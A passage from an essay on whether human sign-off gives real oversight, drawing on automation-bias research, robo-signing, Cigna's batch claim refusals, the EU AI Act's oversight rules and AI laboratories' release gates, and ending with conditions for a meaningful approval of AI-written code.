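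Professionals responded differently in a flight-simulator experiment that the same group published with Susan Heers in 1998. Telling airline pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, whether or not they had been told this. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues had earlier tested accountability in two groups of people, and the results reported in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996) also concern those who perceived themselves as accountable.

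People who feel accountable may be more careful by nature. The pilots' result therefore doesn't show that an employer can make people feel accountable by adding a signature box. Pilots may also have felt so responsible already that the instruction added nothing.

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock (1999) reviewed the wider research and concluded that only some kinds of accountability make people think harder. People have to know before they form an opinion that they will need to explain it to a well-informed audience whose views they can't guess, and who will ask how they reached the decision. A manager who knows that her director wants the release on Friday can satisfy the director by signing. If she will hear about her signature only after a disaster, the prospect of explaining it is too distant to affect how she reads today's change.

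What approvers are held accountable for also affects their decisions. An approver who is blamed for faults but never for delay has a reason to refuse sound work or demand a third opinion, while one with a speed target has the opposite incentive. The pull requests that people approved without comment at He and colleagues' company all carried somebody's name, but it is hard to know how much that affected how carefully people read them.

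### Signatures in bulk

In parts of the United States, a lender that wants to repossess a home has to give the court a sworn statement of what the borrower owes. When defaults rose after 2007, lenders needed many more of these statements. Jeffrey Stephan, who worked for GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month. At eight hours a day, that is about one minute for each. He also said he had no personal knowledge of the facts he was swearing to. The practice became known as robo-signing, and other large lenders did it too.

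GMAC described the fault as procedural, with some justification. When federal regulators examined a sample of foreclosure files in 2011, they found that the borrowers were seriously behind on their payments. But the sworn statement existed so that a judge could rely on someone having checked its contents, and nobody was looking for the few cases where the lender had the wrong amount or the wrong person. In 2012 the five largest mortgage companies agreed to pay about $25 billion to settle claims of robo-signing and other abuses with the federal government and 49 states.

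Software made signing faster still at the American health insurer Cigna. According to a 2023 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, a Cigna system compared each claim's diagnosis with a list of the tests the company would pay for, and sent mismatches to company doctors in batches. Over two months in 2022, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica they signed the refusals without opening a patient's file.

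Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said the system was a simple matching tool that existed to pay doctors faster for routine tests, and that nobody went without care because the patients had already had the tests. Some of those patients could still have to pay for the tests themselves.

If the matching rule was right, a doctor who read each file would mostly have agreed with it, and her time would have been better used elsewhere. A company could reasonably argue this and ask regulators to let it refuse such claims automatically, with doctors checking a sample. Putting a doctor's name on each refusal instead implied to patients that a doctor had considered their case, and hid the fact that whoever wrote the list had made the real decision.

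In both cases, volume grew while the form stayed the same, and nobody had to decide to stop checking. A team that merges three times as many changes under the same approval rule could end up in the same position.

### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people who nominally supervise automated systems often take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and handed control to pilots who had little practice flying manually at high altitude.

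Elaine Herzberg's death in 2018 partly fits the description. An Uber self-driving test car hit her in Arizona while the backup driver was looking at a phone. Federal investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing nothing to counter the complacency that a usually reliable system encourages. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had more control than Elish's argument requires, since she could have watched the road, but the job Uber designed was one that people predictably fail at.

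An engineer who has to approve 50 AI-written changes a day is in a similar position. If one of them causes an outage, she will be on record as the approver, and her employer can say that a person reviewed every change. She can't slow the flow of work, hire another reviewer or make authors explain themselves.

Defenders of personal sign-off reply that making someone senior enough responsible can create the control that Elish finds missing. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and finance chief of a listed American company must personally certify its accounts, and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. They can't check every entry themselves, so they have a strong reason to pay for people and systems that do. British banking rules introduced in 2016 make named senior managers answerable for particular parts of the business. When the Prudential Regulation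 Authority evaluated the rules in 2020, about 95% of the firms it surveyed said the rules had improved individual behaviour, though firms are unlikely to tell their regulator that its rules haven't worked.

Both sides could be right, because they are talking about different signers. A signature from the person who sets the budget and the output target makes it more likely that review gets funded, but a junior engineer's signature does not. A firm like the one He and colleagues studied could require the officer who orders twice as many merges to sign each quarter for the share of changes that people no longer read.

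### What firms, lawmakers and laboratories require

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's retail business had suffered a series of outages and would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon disputed the emphasis on AI, saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that AI-written code had caused none of them.

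Whatever Amazon's policy turns out to be, AI involvement is a poor basis for choosing which changes senior engineers review. At He and colleagues' company, about 90% of pull requests carried the AI label. If a senior engineer had to spend half an hour on each of 90% of the invented team's changes, the reviews would take 216 hours a week, more than twice the time all its reviewers have. A rule based on possible harm would send senior engineers far fewer changes, including risky ones that people wrote by hand. Public projects more often make the author responsible. Rahman and colleagues describe policies that allow AI assistance if the contributor understands, validates and maintains the result.

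Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so it doesn't cover most AI-written code and reports. Providers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject its output and stop it. Bodkin and colleagues note that the article doesn't specify how much understanding is enough. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it.

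Article 14 also contains a two-person rule. When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or another physical trait, the user may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Lawmakers can lift the requirement for policing, migration and border control where they consider it disproportionate, although a false match could do some of the worst harm in those uses. Under the Act's preamble, it may be enough for the system's logs to record the two verifications automatically. A log can show that two people clicked, as it would have at the Sydney hospital, but not whether the second person looked independently. Someone would have to test the pair with false matches to find that out.

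These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as biometric identification and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The leading AI laboratories apply gates to whole models. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. An internal advisory group examines the evidence and makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to promise a pause in development if safeguards fell short. In February 2026 the company rewrote the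 policy around published risk reports and dropped that promise for cases where it has no significant lead over competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). At both companies, the people who can stop a release also answer for its commercial success.

Where a laboratory puts its gate matters as much as who controls it. Bodkin and colleagues point out that laboratories use their newest models internally before releasing them, and that recent high-profile incidents involved unreleased models. A gate at public release would have come too late to prevent those incidents.

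Bodkin and colleagues found that existing gates depend on technical findings about a model, such as dangerous capabilities or signs of misalignment. They knew of no published scheme that requires a laboratory to stop because its staff no longer understand the work. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development, meaning it completes most of a task while a person supervises and approves the output. A person can do both without understanding the output, and Bodkin and colleagues consider such approval meaningless.

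A manager who approves a release because it passed good tests, and who knows what those tests cover, has made a real decision even if she couldn't explain the code. But she can't truthfully say she checked the code, and a laboratory that relies on her signature needs to know whether she checked it or relied on the tests.

### What a meaningful signature needs

An approver needs enough time to decide against approval. Suppose one senior engineer at the invented team has ten hours a week for sign-off. Approving all 480 changes would leave her 75 seconds for each, barely more than Stephan had for a foreclosure document. At 12.5 minutes each, she could sign 48, a tenth of the total. For the other 432, she could instead sign a rule that states which kinds of change may merge without her and the error rate in the latest random sample. She can read that evidence in an hour and has the knowledge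 to judge it.

The approver also has to see the evidence, not just the names of earlier approvers. A useful form would list what the first reviewer examined, what they left unchecked and how the team would undo the release. It could then have a space for her to describe the worst failure she can imagine for this change, an answer she can't copy from the previous change's form.

A competent approver knows the particular work being approved, which seniority doesn't guarantee. A senior engineer from another team may know less about a payment system than the junior engineer who maintains it. As in a comprehension audit, several people could share responsibility for a large piece of work, with each signing for the part they understand and a manager signing to confirm that every important part is covered. European Union law is stricter for medicines, requiring a person with specified education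 and experience to certify every batch before sale.

Finally, the approver must be able to refuse without having to win an argument and without damaging her career. Zhao and colleagues mention that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's preparation. In Dismukes and Berman's observations, first officers challenged captains less than half as often as captains challenged them. An approver who reports to the author's manager is in much the same position on the day of a promised launch.

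A team can check its records to see whether anyone ever refuses a change. If 5% of changes contain a serious error and the first reviewer catches 60% of those, 2% of the changes that reach the approver are still faulty. If she also catches 60% of the faulty changes she sees, she should send back about 1.2% of all changes, or roughly five in 400. The chance that she would send back none in 400 is under 1%. A perfect record of approvals could mean that the work is better than the team thought or that both reviewers miss the same kinds of error, but it could also mean that she has stopped reading or doesn't feel free to say no. To find out, it would be better to plant a few known faults among the changes she receives, and ask her privately about any she approves, than to set her a quota of refusals, which would only teach her to reject harmless changes.
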